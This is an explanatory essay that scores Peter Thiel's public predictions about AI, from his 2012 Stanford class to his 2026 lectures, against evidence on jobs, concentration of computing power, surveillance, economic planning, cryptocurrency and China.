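# Peter Thiel's Predictions about AI and How They Turned Out

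## Who Peter Thiel is and what he has said about AI

Peter Thiel is an American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. He has spoken publicly about artificial intelligence for well over a decade, and three of his claims have become well known: that computers complement workers rather than replace them, that "AI is communist", and that AI can now pass for human in written conversation but may not end a long slowdown in technology.

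Thiel invested early in AI and also funded people who worried about its dangers. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a LessWrong forum post with a partial transcript of his interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, lists him as a founding investor in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a major investor in DeepMind, a London laboratory now owned by Google. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, so his first money there was closer to a donation. The post also lists him as an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger from AI more capable than people.

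Thiel has a more direct interest through Palantir, the large military contractor he chairs. *Vance's Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are 'Sleepwalking Into Armageddon'* (Buchanan, 2026) describes how Palantir's software is used on battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East to gather data on targets. The software works alongside human analysts, so the claim about complements fairly describes what Palantir sells. Strict AI rules could also cost him money. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that critics think the villain of his recent lectures resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses. These interests are a reason to check his claims more carefully, but they do not explain everything he says, since he has money in AI companies and gains nothing obvious by calling AI communist.

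### The 2012 Stanford class

A detailed early record of Thiel's views on AI comes from a startup course he taught at Stanford in spring 2012. Blake Masters, a student who later wrote *Zero to One* with him, turned his class notes into essays, including one on AI from class 17, "Deep Thought". In *Notes Essays*, Masters (2012) warns that the text is not a transcript, so any single phrase may be Masters's rather than Thiel's. Wang's *Lecture notes by Peter Thiel* reprints long passages from the same notes, so Masters is still the only source for what Thiel said in class.

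Thiel began by arguing that AI could be more varied than human minds, although people tend to think of humans as varied and computers as all alike. He described human intelligence as a small part of what evolution might produce across the universe. Evolution can only move by gradual steps, so it produces birds but never supersonic birds with titanium wings. Engineers don't have that constraint, so they could build a still wider range of minds. People usually place AI a little above Einstein on a scale of intelligence that starts with a mouse. Thiel saw no reason in principle why the scale should stop there.

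The class called this "strong AI." It is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, though definitions differ. Thiel also brought up the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. It judges a machine by whether people who converse with it in writing can tell it from a human. Thiel treated it as the classic test and said the public had lately become more interested in whether computers could understand feelings.

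Thiel then discussed how machines affect work. When a *complement* gets cheaper or better, it makes a worker's labour more valuable, as a good spreadsheet may do for an accountant. A *substitute* does the worker's task instead, so the labour loses value, as hand weavers' labour did when power looms spread. Thiel described two views of machines. In the "Luddite" view, they are substitutes, and people should destroy them before they replace workers. In the "Ricardo" view, named after the economist David Ricardo, people gain by dividing work with machines, much as two countries gain by trade.

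Ricardo's logic holds even when one side is better at everything. Suppose a machine is a hundred times as fast as a person at sifting bank records and twice as fast at judging the suspicious ones. An hour of machine time saves a hundred human hours if spent on sifting, but only two if spent on judging. As long as machine time is scarce, it is more efficient for the machine to sift and the person to judge. Thiel's example was fraud at PayPal. There were too many transactions for people to check, and the fraudsters changed their methods too often for software alone to catch them, so the company had computers do the heavy calculation and people make the final decisions. He described Palantir as taking the same approach.

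But he also thought the argument might fail if an AI could do 3,000 times what humans can do "across everything". He questioned whether such an AI would bother to trade with us, since humans don't trade with monkeys or mice. In the textbook theory, a bigger gap in ability does not by itself remove the gains from trade, so the exception needs another premise, such as that dealing with people would use more of the machine's resources than their help was worth, or that it could take what they had. Masters records Thiel's conclusion that the Luddite view may have some merit in extreme cases, but no such premise.

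Thiel suggested that AI, like most technology, would give people steadily more control over the world until it became superhuman "and we lose control altogether". Later in the session he asked his three guests, who all built AI or data software, how dangerous AI was, which he called the key existential question in the field. Eric Jonas of the startup Prior Knowledge said he spent more time worrying about cash flow. Scott Brown of Vicarious, a company that wanted to build generally intelligent machines, thought developers should treat the work with as much reverence as bombs or super-viruses, but he did not expect a sudden takeover. Thiel observed that both seemed to think it would work out, but the notes do not record his own answer.

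He was much less definite about timing. He said it "might still be too early for AI" and recalled products that had come too soon, such as supersonic airliners and the smartphones of 1999. The closest he came to giving a date was to say that "something like AI" could follow within a few years if computing power began doubling faster than every eighteen months. He then pressed the guests on the field's record of broken promises and compared the wait for AI to waiting for a bag at an airport. Each passing minute makes it more likely that the bag is about to appear, until so many have passed that it is probably lost.

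In 2012, Thiel thought that AGI could be built, that it might far exceed human ability, and that it was a real threat to human control, but he did not know when it would come. In the first class of the course, he had also said that people underestimate two possible futures: a collapse caused by some new technology, and a "singularity" in which AI changes things in ways no one can predict.

In class 17, Thiel compared AI with biotechnology, where a new drug took ten years and $1.3 billion. He said AI had no regulator and that a founder could work on it in a basement for one or several million dollars, but "it won't cost $1 billion". This suggested that almost anyone could afford to develop AI. By February 2024, on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, he was talking about AI's "incredible returns to scale", which is close to the opposite.

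### What he has claimed since

*Zero to One* (2014) took its main claim about computers from the optimistic half of the class, which drew on Ricardo, and in 2015 Thiel made a forecast about jobs. In a May 2016 episode of *Conversations with Bill Kristol*, the political commentator's interview series, he sounded less enthusiastic about AI in general. He disliked the term as a buzzword that could mean the next generation of computers, the last computer humans will ever build "and everything in between". He also said he was "far more worried about the lack of good technologies" than about dangerous ones.

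That second worry is his stagnation thesis, the claim that technological progress has slowed since about 1970 everywhere except in computing. He calls the two sides of this divide *atoms*, meaning physical technology such as energy, transport and medicine, and *bits*, meaning information technology.

Thiel's slogan that AI is communist dates from 31 January 2018, when he debated Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, at Stanford. Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018) quotes it along with his companion claim that cryptocurrency is libertarian. He repeated both claims in 2019 at COSM, a technology conference, and Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021) reports that he gave centralisation as the reason. Boing Boing (2019) quotes another speech from 2019, in which he linked AI to surveillance and to the all-seeing eye of Sauron,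 the villain of *The Lord of the Rings*.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. Thiel first assessed it in *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines* (Hewitt, 2023), where he said it was a very big event but that people would exaggerate it.

Since then he has talked more and more about regulation. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) covers Thiel's attack on Pope Leo XIV, who had called for AI rules. In closed lectures in Nashville that autumn, Thiel described such rules as a path to world government under the Antichrist, the deceiver whom some Christians expect before the end of the world. The lectures are public only through leaked recordings.

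Thiel's main claims about AI fall into four types: dated forecasts, undated forecasts, observations and slogans. A forecast predicts an outcome, and a dated one also includes a time. An observation describes how things already are. A slogan is a phrase too vague to be true or false until someone specifies what it means.

| Date | Occasion | Claim | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2012 | Stanford class 17, notes by Masters | It "might still be too early for AI" | Observation, hedged |
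| Spring 2012 | The same class | Launching an AI product "won't cost $1 billion" | Undated forecast |
| 2014 | *Zero to One* | Computers complement workers and do not replace them | Undated forecast |
| May 2016 | Conversations with Bill Kristol | Software that grasps the meaning of words "still seems very far away" | Undated forecast |
| 31 January 2018 | Stanford debate, in Stanford News | "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist" | Slogan |
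| 15 February 2023 | Interview with Hewitt | ChatGPT is "probably the biggest event in tech since maybe the launch of the iPhone" | Observation, hedged |
| February 2024 | Conversations with Tyler | AI will solve all US Math Olympiad problems "within three to five years" | Dated forecast, second-hand |
| February 2024 | The same talk | AI looks "much worse for the math people than the word people" | Undated forecast |
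| August 2024 | Joe Rogan's podcast, in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* | "It's gonna be outlawed, it's gonna be regulated" | Undated forecast |
| 2024 to 2026 | Several interviews | LLMs passed the Turing test, but may not end stagnation | Observation, then a hedged forecast |
| 30 June 2026 | Aspen Ideas Festival, in Walters | By calling for AI regulation the pope unwittingly serves China's communists | Slogan |
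| 28 September and 5 October 2026 | Nashville lectures, in Tuddenham | AI regulation leads towards a "one world government" | Undated forecast |

### How to score such claims

A forecast gets full credit only if it states an outcome that anyone could check and a date by which to check it. Without a date, it can come true but can hardly fail, because the forecaster can always ask for more time. "It's gonna be regulated" has no date, so it is fair to judge it by whether events have moved towards it or away from it, and to give less credit or blame either way.

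Thiel's slogans can only be judged once they are restated as claims that could prove false. "AI is communist" might mean that fewer and fewer organisations can afford to build the best models, or that governments gain more power from AI than their citizens do. The reasons Thiel gave should decide which reading to use, because otherwise an evaluator could pick one that is too easy or impossible to meet. Thiel also says that "AI" covers everything from the next gadget to a machine that outthinks everyone. Each forecast should therefore be tested against the kind of AI it describes, since a forecast about office software does not fail because AGI turns out differently.

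The more Thiel hedges a prediction, the less credit or blame he should get for how it turns out. His remark about the iPhone uses both "probably" and "maybe" in one short sentence, so it should count for little either way. Forecasts he repeats from other people should also count for less, since they mainly show whom he listens to.

In February 2024, Thiel told Cowen that people had told him AI models would solve all the US Math Olympiad problems within three to five years. This forecast has a clear enough outcome and clear dates, February 2027 to February 2029. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems that require full proofs.

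The result came early. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.24 per cent on the March 2026 contest, a year after the top models had scored close to zero. The score comes from MathArena, a testing project at ETH Zurich. It uses new competition problems, so the answers are unlikely to have been in a model's training data (*MathArena*, 2025). Three AI models graded the proofs, to offset a model's tendency to overrate its own work.

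The forecast was right if it is treated as a deadline, because it was met almost three years early. A strict judge could object that 95 per cent is not "all", but that matters little with so much time left. As an estimate of when it would happen, the forecast was about eleven months too late, even at the early end of its range. Either way, most of the credit belongs to the people Thiel was quoting.

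Thiel himself added the prediction that mathematical talent would lose status. He argued that society uses mathematics to select people even for jobs that hardly need it, such as surgery, and he expected AI to reverse this, just as computers had undermined chess as a measure of intelligence. The Olympiad score supports the first step of his argument, that machines can do the mathematics. Whether the rest follows depends on what happens to admissions, hiring and pay, and Thiel gave no measure or date for those.

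## "Complements, not substitutes": does AI replace workers?

Thiel argued in chapter 12 of *Zero to One* that computers are "complements for humans, not substitutes". He repeated the argument in a September 2014 *Financial Times* article, "Robots Are Our Saviours, Not the Enemy". Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014) quotes the article at length.

### The argument

Thiel was answering a common fear that computers would replace American workers as cheap foreign labour had. He agreed that foreign workers could take Americans' jobs, because people everywhere can do much the same work and some abroad accept lower pay.

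Thiel thought computers complement people because the two have opposite strengths. People can make plans and decide what to do in complicated situations but cope badly with huge amounts of data, while computers are the reverse. His example was a Google system from 2012 that ran on 16,000 processors. After scanning 10 million YouTube thumbnails, it could identify a cat with 75 per cent accuracy, while an average four-year-old makes no mistakes. Two parties gain most from dividing up work when their abilities differ most, so he expected people to gain more from working with computers than from trading with each other.

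He also argued that foreign workers compete for resources as well as jobs. As Chinese workers get richer, they buy more petrol, which raises the price for Americans. Machines, he argued, need only a little electricity. "Computers do not eat," he wrote in the article. This premise has held up poorly, because data centres now buy enough electricity to compete with households and factories for it. But his argument depends mostly on the claim about judgment.

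He therefore predicted that the most valuable companies of the coming decades would empower people rather than try to make them obsolete. He expected better technology to let lawyers, doctors and teachers do more. Computers might do some of their tasks, he wrote, but could not combine them effectively.

Thiel allowed one exception, "strong AI" that outdoes people in every important way, but he didn't expect it soon, writing that "replacement by computers is a worry for the 22nd century." In context, that line is about strong AI, so it doesn't by itself rule out software taking over a particular job much earlier. Thiel rules that out in the rest of the chapter by assuming that software will continue to lack judgment.

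### The PayPal case

Thiel's main evidence was again PayPal's fight against fraud. In mid-2000 the company was losing more than $10 million a month to credit card fraud while handling hundreds or thousands of transactions a minute. Its engineers first wrote software that cancelled suspicious payments, but the thieves noticed within an hour or two and changed their methods. The engineers then adopted the division of work Thiel had described at Stanford, in which software flagged the most suspicious payments and people decided on them. They called the system Igor, after a Russian fraudster who had boasted that they would never stop him.

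PayPal made its first quarterly profit in early 2002, after losing $29.3 million in the same quarter a year earlier. Thiel credits Igor, although a fast-growing company's profits have many causes. The case does show that people working with the software of 2000 did better than that software alone.

To see what happens when the software improves, suppose a fraud analyst can check 100 payments a day, always judges them correctly, and saves the company $200 with each fraud she stops.

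| Stage (all numbers invented) | Frauds among her 100 payments | What her work is worth per day |
|---|---|---|
| No filter: 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent | 0.1 | $20 |
| A filter flags payments, and 1 in 5 of those is fraudulent | 20 | $4,000 |
| Software also judges flagged payments as well as she does, for 5 cents each | 20 | $5 |

The filter makes her work 200 times as valuable. Once software can also make the final decisions, the company has no reason to pay her more than the $5 it would cost to have software make them, even though she is as good at her job as before and the company still saves $4,000 a day. If she could still catch one fraud a day that the software missed, that would be worth $200, so she would be paid for how much better her judgment was than the software's. Thiel's argument therefore depends on human judgment staying much better than software's.

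Brad DeLong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a different problem within days of the article. In his reply, which the World Economic Forum republished as *Will robots make our lives better or worse?*, he granted that computers will make some workers enormously productive but doubted that those workers would be well paid for it. Water is essential but cheap because its price depends on the value of the last drop, not on water's overall usefulness. DeLong argued that pay similarly depends on what workers could earn elsewhere. Factory workers in 1840s Manchester had the highest productivity the world had seen, yet their wages reflected what they would have earned in the potato fields of Ireland.

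By this logic, the analyst in the second row might still earn an ordinary office wage if enough other people could do her job. DeLong thought workers would do well only if jobs outside the automated part of the economy stayed valuable, especially jobs that depend on talking, personal warmth or creativity. He thought this might happen but called it "far from being a safe bet". LLMs have made it less likely, because they also do some of the talking and writing.

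### From "maybe never" to "a game of substitution"

In February 2015 Thiel went further than the book, telling a conference held by *The Economist* that artificially intelligent robots did not threaten middle-class jobs in the US. CNNMoney's *Peter Thiel* quotes him as saying, "It might happen in 100 years, maybe never." He blamed globalisation for the pressure on the middle class and called technology a scapegoat.

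By February 2024, Thiel was less sure that AI would complement workers rather than replace them. After his talk with Tyler Cowen, someone in the audience asked whether technology would leave more people unable to contribute to the economy. Thiel answered that the Luddites had been wrong for a long time, but that AI scared him somewhat. "Maybe it's less complementary, more a game of substitution," he said, according to the Conversations with Tyler transcript. He added that he would still favour AI even if someone convinced him of that, because he thought the world was heading for disaster without it.

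In 2014 Thiel had argued that people should welcome computers because they would not replace workers. He did not retract that claim in 2024, but he granted that AI might replace workers and thought it was worth having even so.

### What has happened to jobs

Computers had a mixed record of complementing workers even before ChatGPT. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), earlier research found that technology that assists workers has created new occupations, as Thiel's argument would predict. In recent decades, though, the demand for labour from such technology has not kept up with the demand lost to automation.

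The best evidence that AI is now replacing some workers comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data on millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026. They compared occupations more exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do more of their tasks, with less exposed ones. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy.

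The gap has grown steadily since Brynjolfsson and his co-authors first reported it in August 2025, when they put the relative decline at 13 per cent. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) notes that the decline was also sharper where AI automates work than where it assists people. Brynjolfsson's team suggests that tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and struggle to write down, may protect experienced workers. If so, Thiel was partly right, because AI may still complement people with enough judgment while it substitutes for beginners, whose tasks are easier to specify.

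It is less clear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which made companies more cautious about hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the three authors reply that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began before ChatGPT could have caused it, so AI probably does not account for the whole 19 per cent. However, the early start does not explain why the gap kept widening into 2026, and AI is a more plausible cause of that part.

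Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looked for disruption across the labour market by tracking the share of workers in each occupation over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In an article for Brookings, they reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), they found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was widely used. They saw no link between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. Kelly (2026) reported in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* that by June 2026 the researchers still saw no major rise in unemployment from AI, and that they compared its effect to that of the early internet.

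The two sets of findings are compatible. If one in ten workers in the exposed occupations were aged 22 to 25 (again an invented figure), a 19 per cent shortfall among them would remove about two jobs in every hundred. Companies could offset even that loss by hiring older workers. The shortfall would barely show in a measure covering workers of all ages, but it would matter a great deal to people looking for a first job.

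Predictions of mass replacement have not come true so far either. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment.

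Thiel's 2015 forecast has held up if it means that AI would not damage the middle class as a whole within a few years. But he also said the threat was a century away, if it ever came, and eleven years later it already looks real for young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

### Do people still improve the result?

The question in the PayPal case was whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse, often because people can't tell when to overrule it.

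That fits PayPal in 2000, when the analysts had better judgment than the software. It also shows that combining people with AI can fail once the AI is better at the task. Most of these experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's, so that failure is more likely now for any task where AI has since overtaken people.

Medicine was one of Thiel's own examples of work that computers would not take over. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let a random half of them use the LLM GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, the researchers had written its instructions carefully and given it the facts of each case, which a doctor would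 first have to get from the patient.

### Which companies became valuable

Palantir is the obvious test of Thiel's business forecast, since he presented it in the chapter as a model for companies that help experts instead of replacing them. Its revenue was about $4.5 billion in 2025, so he was clearly right that such a company can get rich.

It is much less clear that such companies will be the *most* valuable, since some AI companies are pursuing the kind of goal he advised against. OpenAI, for example, says it wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

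The forecast is also hard to score because the same product can help some workers and replace others. Anthropic's study of 2 million conversations with its model Claude suggested that AI was changing how people work, not whether they work, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). A programmer may use Claude to write more software, while a company may use it to avoid hiring a second programmer. Thiel sorted companies by what their founders intend, but customers mostly decide whether general-purpose AI assists workers or replaces them.

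### Math people and word people

In the same 2024 conversation, Cowen asked whether writers, pundits and others who work with words would lose their influence to LLMs. Thiel said he expected the opposite, since AI seemed "much worse for the math people than the word people". His prediction holds only if AI substitutes for mathematicians, which is hard to reconcile with his book's argument that AI complements workers. If it does, an AI that is good at mathematics should make mathematicians more valuable.

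Thiel supported this claim with a forecast about the US Math Olympiad that he had heard from others, and the forecast came true early. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems.

The available evidence gives little support to Thiel's conclusion about who would suffer. Writers were among the first to lose work. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online freelance platform had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent. These figures date from before AI could do most programming tasks.

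Later numbers are more mixed. *Forget the STEM safety net* (Angelo, 2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York data on unemployment by college major. Computer engineering had the second-highest rate, at 7.8 per cent, which fits Thiel's view, but anthropology had the highest, and aerospace engineering had only 2.2 per cent. LinkedIn reported that job postings mentioning "storytellers" had doubled in a year, which also fits, although the increase could be small if there were few such postings to begin with. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, and they don't show that mathematical workers as a group are doing worse than people who work with words.

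## "AI is communist": does AI concentrate power?

Thiel's best-known line about AI concerns who controls it. He said it on 31 January 2018 in his Stanford debate with Reid Hoffman, after the moderator, the historian Niall Ferguson, asked whether politics would stay divided between left and right or split along a new line. crypto.news' *Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman* reports that Thiel called such predictions a "treacherous business" but was curious about the pull between centralisation and decentralisation. The technology site CTOvision printed a fuller version of his next remark, "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing." He then put the same thought in more ideological terms, saying "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist."

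A technology is *centralising* if it works best, or pays most, when a few large owners or one government control it. Hoffman largely agreed that AI fits this description, according to crypto.news, but he called crypto "anarchy" and AI "the rule of law". His comparison leaves out much of the rule of law's appeal, which is that it also binds the people in charge. He did warn, according to Stanford News, that authoritarian regimes had learned to "game" technology to oppress people.

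### How Thiel developed the line

Thiel turned the slogan into a forecast at the COSM conference in 2019. In Mind Matters' transcript, *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel*, he compares opinion about computers to a pendulum. In 1969 people expected a few giant machines to run everything. In 1999 they expected the internet to break up large institutions, and by 2019 they again expected a few companies and governments to control the world's information. Thiel predicted a slow swing back towards decentralisation and privacy.

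Thiel warned about surveillance and the eye of Sauron in his November 2019 *Wriston Lecture* at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York.

Thiel added economic planning two months later. In *The Sovereign Individual*, Davidson and Rees-Mogg (1997) had expected small, largely self-governing places like Hong Kong to flourish in the information age. In his preface to the reissue, dated 6 January 2020, Thiel wrote that they had missed the rise of China. He described AI and crypto as two poles of a conflict over the future, and wrote that AI could in theory let someone "centrally control an entire economy". He called AI the Chinese Communist Party's favourite technology.

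The slogan therefore combines claims about ownership, surveillance and planning, and any of them could be true without the others.

### Who owns the computers

A leading AI model is expensive to train but cheap to run for each additional customer. If a hypothetical model costs $1 billion to train and $5 a year to run for each user, a company with 100 million users breaks even at $15 per user in the first year, but one with 10 million needs $105. The larger company can then spend more on computing power for its next model. In 2018, the usual explanation for AI's concentration was private data, such as Google's store of searches. Computing power matters more for LLMs, because anyone can collect much of the text on the public web.

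*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gathered data on 500 large machines that train and run AI. Companies owned about 40 per cent of the total computing power in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities shrank. About three quarters of the total was in the US and 15 per cent in China. The data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain.

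The chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the year ending January 2023 to more than $200 billion three years later.

Open-weight models are the main evidence against the view that AI concentrates power. Their makers publish the trained parameters, so a company that downloads one avoids the $1 billion in the example above and pays only to run the model. The best open-weight models now come from China. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in their share of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

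Cowen asked Thiel in 2024 whether he would bet on open-source AI as a decentralising force. According to the Conversations with Tyler transcript, Thiel doubted that it was the main variable and said he wasn't sure Linux, the free rival to Microsoft's Windows, had changed much. That understates the influence of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers and, through Android, most of its phones. But he had a point about who makes the models. Although people can use a model they download, few organisations can afford to train the next one, and developers can stop publishing their models at any time. So far, his 2019 bet on decentralisation has gone wrong for the most capable models and fairly well for the ones just behind them.

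"AI is centralizing" is more accurate than "AI is communist", because communism ordinarily means that the community or the state owns the means of production. Private investors own most of Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, and the companies that build models compete fiercely for customers. Economists would call that an oligopoly. The US government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which is closer to communism in that sense, but Intel has only a small part of the AI market.

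Thiel also expected Silicon Valley to keep its power or gain more if the next decade or two were mostly about AI, though he didn't like this conclusion. He told Cowen he had thought San Francisco "had at least committed suicide" and that the industry could move on from it. Crypto companies had spread across the US and abroad, but AI was gathering in Silicon Valley.

That has held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and Nvidia are based within an hour's drive. The computers are mostly in places with cheaper land and power, such as Texas and Virginia. London and several Chinese cities also have leading laboratories, so the Bay Area dominates the American industry more than it dominates AI worldwide.

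### Watching people

Surveillance used to need a lot of people. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff, plus even more informants, to watch a population of 16 million. Cameras alone did not change this much, since someone still had to look at the pictures. Face recognition removes that limit because software can search millions of images for one person, and language models can do something similar with messages. A government that needs fewer watchers also depends less on their loyalty.

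Thiel told Hewitt in 2023 that in China "everyone is monitored at all times in all places". This is an exaggeration, but there is good evidence that the technology helps the Communist Party. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched Chinese government contracts for face recognition with records of local protests. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and places that had bought more then had less unrest. The companies that won these contracts later developed more products, including commercial ones, so repression and innovation supported each other.

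Democracies buy the same kind of tools. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) counted at least 75 countries that used AI for surveillance, including 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. It did not count how many people each country watches or record what happens to them. In April 2025 the US immigration agency ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for software to help find and deport people. The European Union has banned most police use of live face recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions for serious crimes.

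Thiel argued to Hewitt that a technology can favor one kind of politics even though people decide how to use it. That seems about right for surveillance. AI makes watching people cheaper for any government, but courts and parliaments in Europe can still stop it, while nobody outside the Communist Party can in China.

### Could AI plan an economy?

The planning claim is the closest to actual communism. Under central planning, officials decide what each factory makes and which materials it gets. Economists since Ludwig von Mises in 1920 have argued that nobody can do this sensibly without market prices. Thiel calls this difficulty the "calculation problem" in his preface.

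Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known version of the argument against central planning in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. Each decides how much to use based on facts that only it has, such as how easily its machines could switch to another metal. A central planner would need to collect all those facts, but many are habits and hunches that nobody has written down, and they keep changing.

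Better computers solve part of this problem. The economist Oskar Lange argued in 1967 that a computer could solve the planner's equations, and he regarded the market as an old-fashioned calculating device. AI could also estimate facts that factories never report. But managers who want tin have an incentive to exaggerate their need if they don't have to pay for it, as they would in a market. Data are also a problem, because an AI would learn what people value mostly from what they have bought at market prices, and full planning would eliminate those prices.

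Thiel faced this objection in public eleven days after the date on his preface. *China, Globalization, Capitalism, Silicon Valley, Political Correctness, and Exceptionalism* (Thiel and Robinson, 2020) records his interview with Peter Robinson at a meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, which Hayek founded. Robinson read out Hayek's view that the all-knowing planner was "a somewhat comic fiction" and asked whether AI would overturn it. Thiel said that was unclear and that people exaggerated what AI could do. He thought it more likely that farmers would go on selling cabbages in the market while face recognition tracked everyone, a hybrid that "might work for longer than we'd like".

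This modest version fits the evidence much better than the preface does. No country lets AI run its economy. *The AI Economist* (Zheng et al., 2022) trained an AI to set taxes in a simulated economy, where it balanced equality and output better than a standard formula did. But the AI controlled only the taxes, and the simulated workers still traded materials at prices they chose. Amazon uses AI for very large-scale planning in its own warehouses, but it buys and sells in markets it doesn't control. Even DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes some of the best-known open-weight models, grew out of a hedge fund, which makes money by trading at market prices.

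### Does crypto disperse power?

By contrast, Thiel claims that cryptocurrency takes power away from governments. Bitcoin works without a bank because thousands of computers keep copies of the same ledger, and a payment needs only the owner's secret key. At COSM he used e-gold, an earlier electronic currency, to explain why it matters that no company runs Bitcoin. E-gold had servers in several countries, but a single company ran it, so the US government could prosecute its owners and shut the system down.

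Thiel said that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators learned to trace electronic payments more precisely than they ever could trace cash. By 2024 he was less confident about Bitcoin too. He said on Conversations with Tyler that "maybe physical cash is still better than Bitcoin" for people who want privacy, although he thought Bitcoin was still very good for a one-time transfer of money out of a particular government's reach.

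He was right about cash. Bitcoin's ledger is public and shows every payment between numbered addresses. If a user sells coins through an exchange that checks identities, investigators can connect an address to a name and trace earlier payments. In October 2025, US prosecutors said they had taken control of 127,271 bitcoins, then worth about $15 billion, which they linked to forced-labour scam compounds in Cambodia.

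Tracing money is easier than getting it back, though. In February 2025 hackers whom the FBI tied to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Two months later Bybit's chief executive said that about 69 per cent of it was still traceable but only about 4 per cent had been frozen. In this case North Korea's government was the main beneficiary of crypto's ability to put money beyond other governments' control.

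Large institutions have also become involved in crypto. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a national Bitcoin reserve, stocked with coins the government had confiscated. In July he signed a law requiring issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that keep a fixed value against the dollar, to be able to freeze them on a lawful order. By then one fund run by the asset manager BlackRock held more than 700,000 bitcoins, over 3 per cent of all that can ever exist. Many owners now trust a large company with their coins, much as they would a bank. China has banned crypto trading and mining since 2021, which is consistent with Thiel's claim that the Communist Party dislikes crypto.

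### Was China "not even in the running"?

In 2019 Thiel treated China as a serious technological threat. He told the COSM audience that centralised communism was poor at creating things but that Chinese companies were "extremely fast at copying". He compared this to the atom bomb, which the Soviet Union copied within four years.

LLMs made Thiel reconsider, and in February 2024 he told Cowen, "Maybe the large language models are not really communist." He reasoned that China's censors might have to cripple a model to stop it from explaining who Winnie the Pooh is, because critics use that name for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. He also gave the opposite argument, that China would put AI to use faster because it would not hesitate to train it on its whole population. He asked whether a technology "that China cannot match" might push China to invade Taiwan within a year or two, but China has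 not invaded.

Six months later, on Joe Rogan's podcast, he went further and said it was possible that China was "not even in the running", this time because the party might hold AI back itself. In the partial transcript in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he imagined that the party saw perhaps an 80 per cent chance that its internet companies would strengthen its control and a 20 per cent risk that they would weaken it. He suggested that this risk may have been too high for the party, since it had pushed aside founders such as Jack Ma of Alibaba. He called this very speculative and said he was not at all sure of it.

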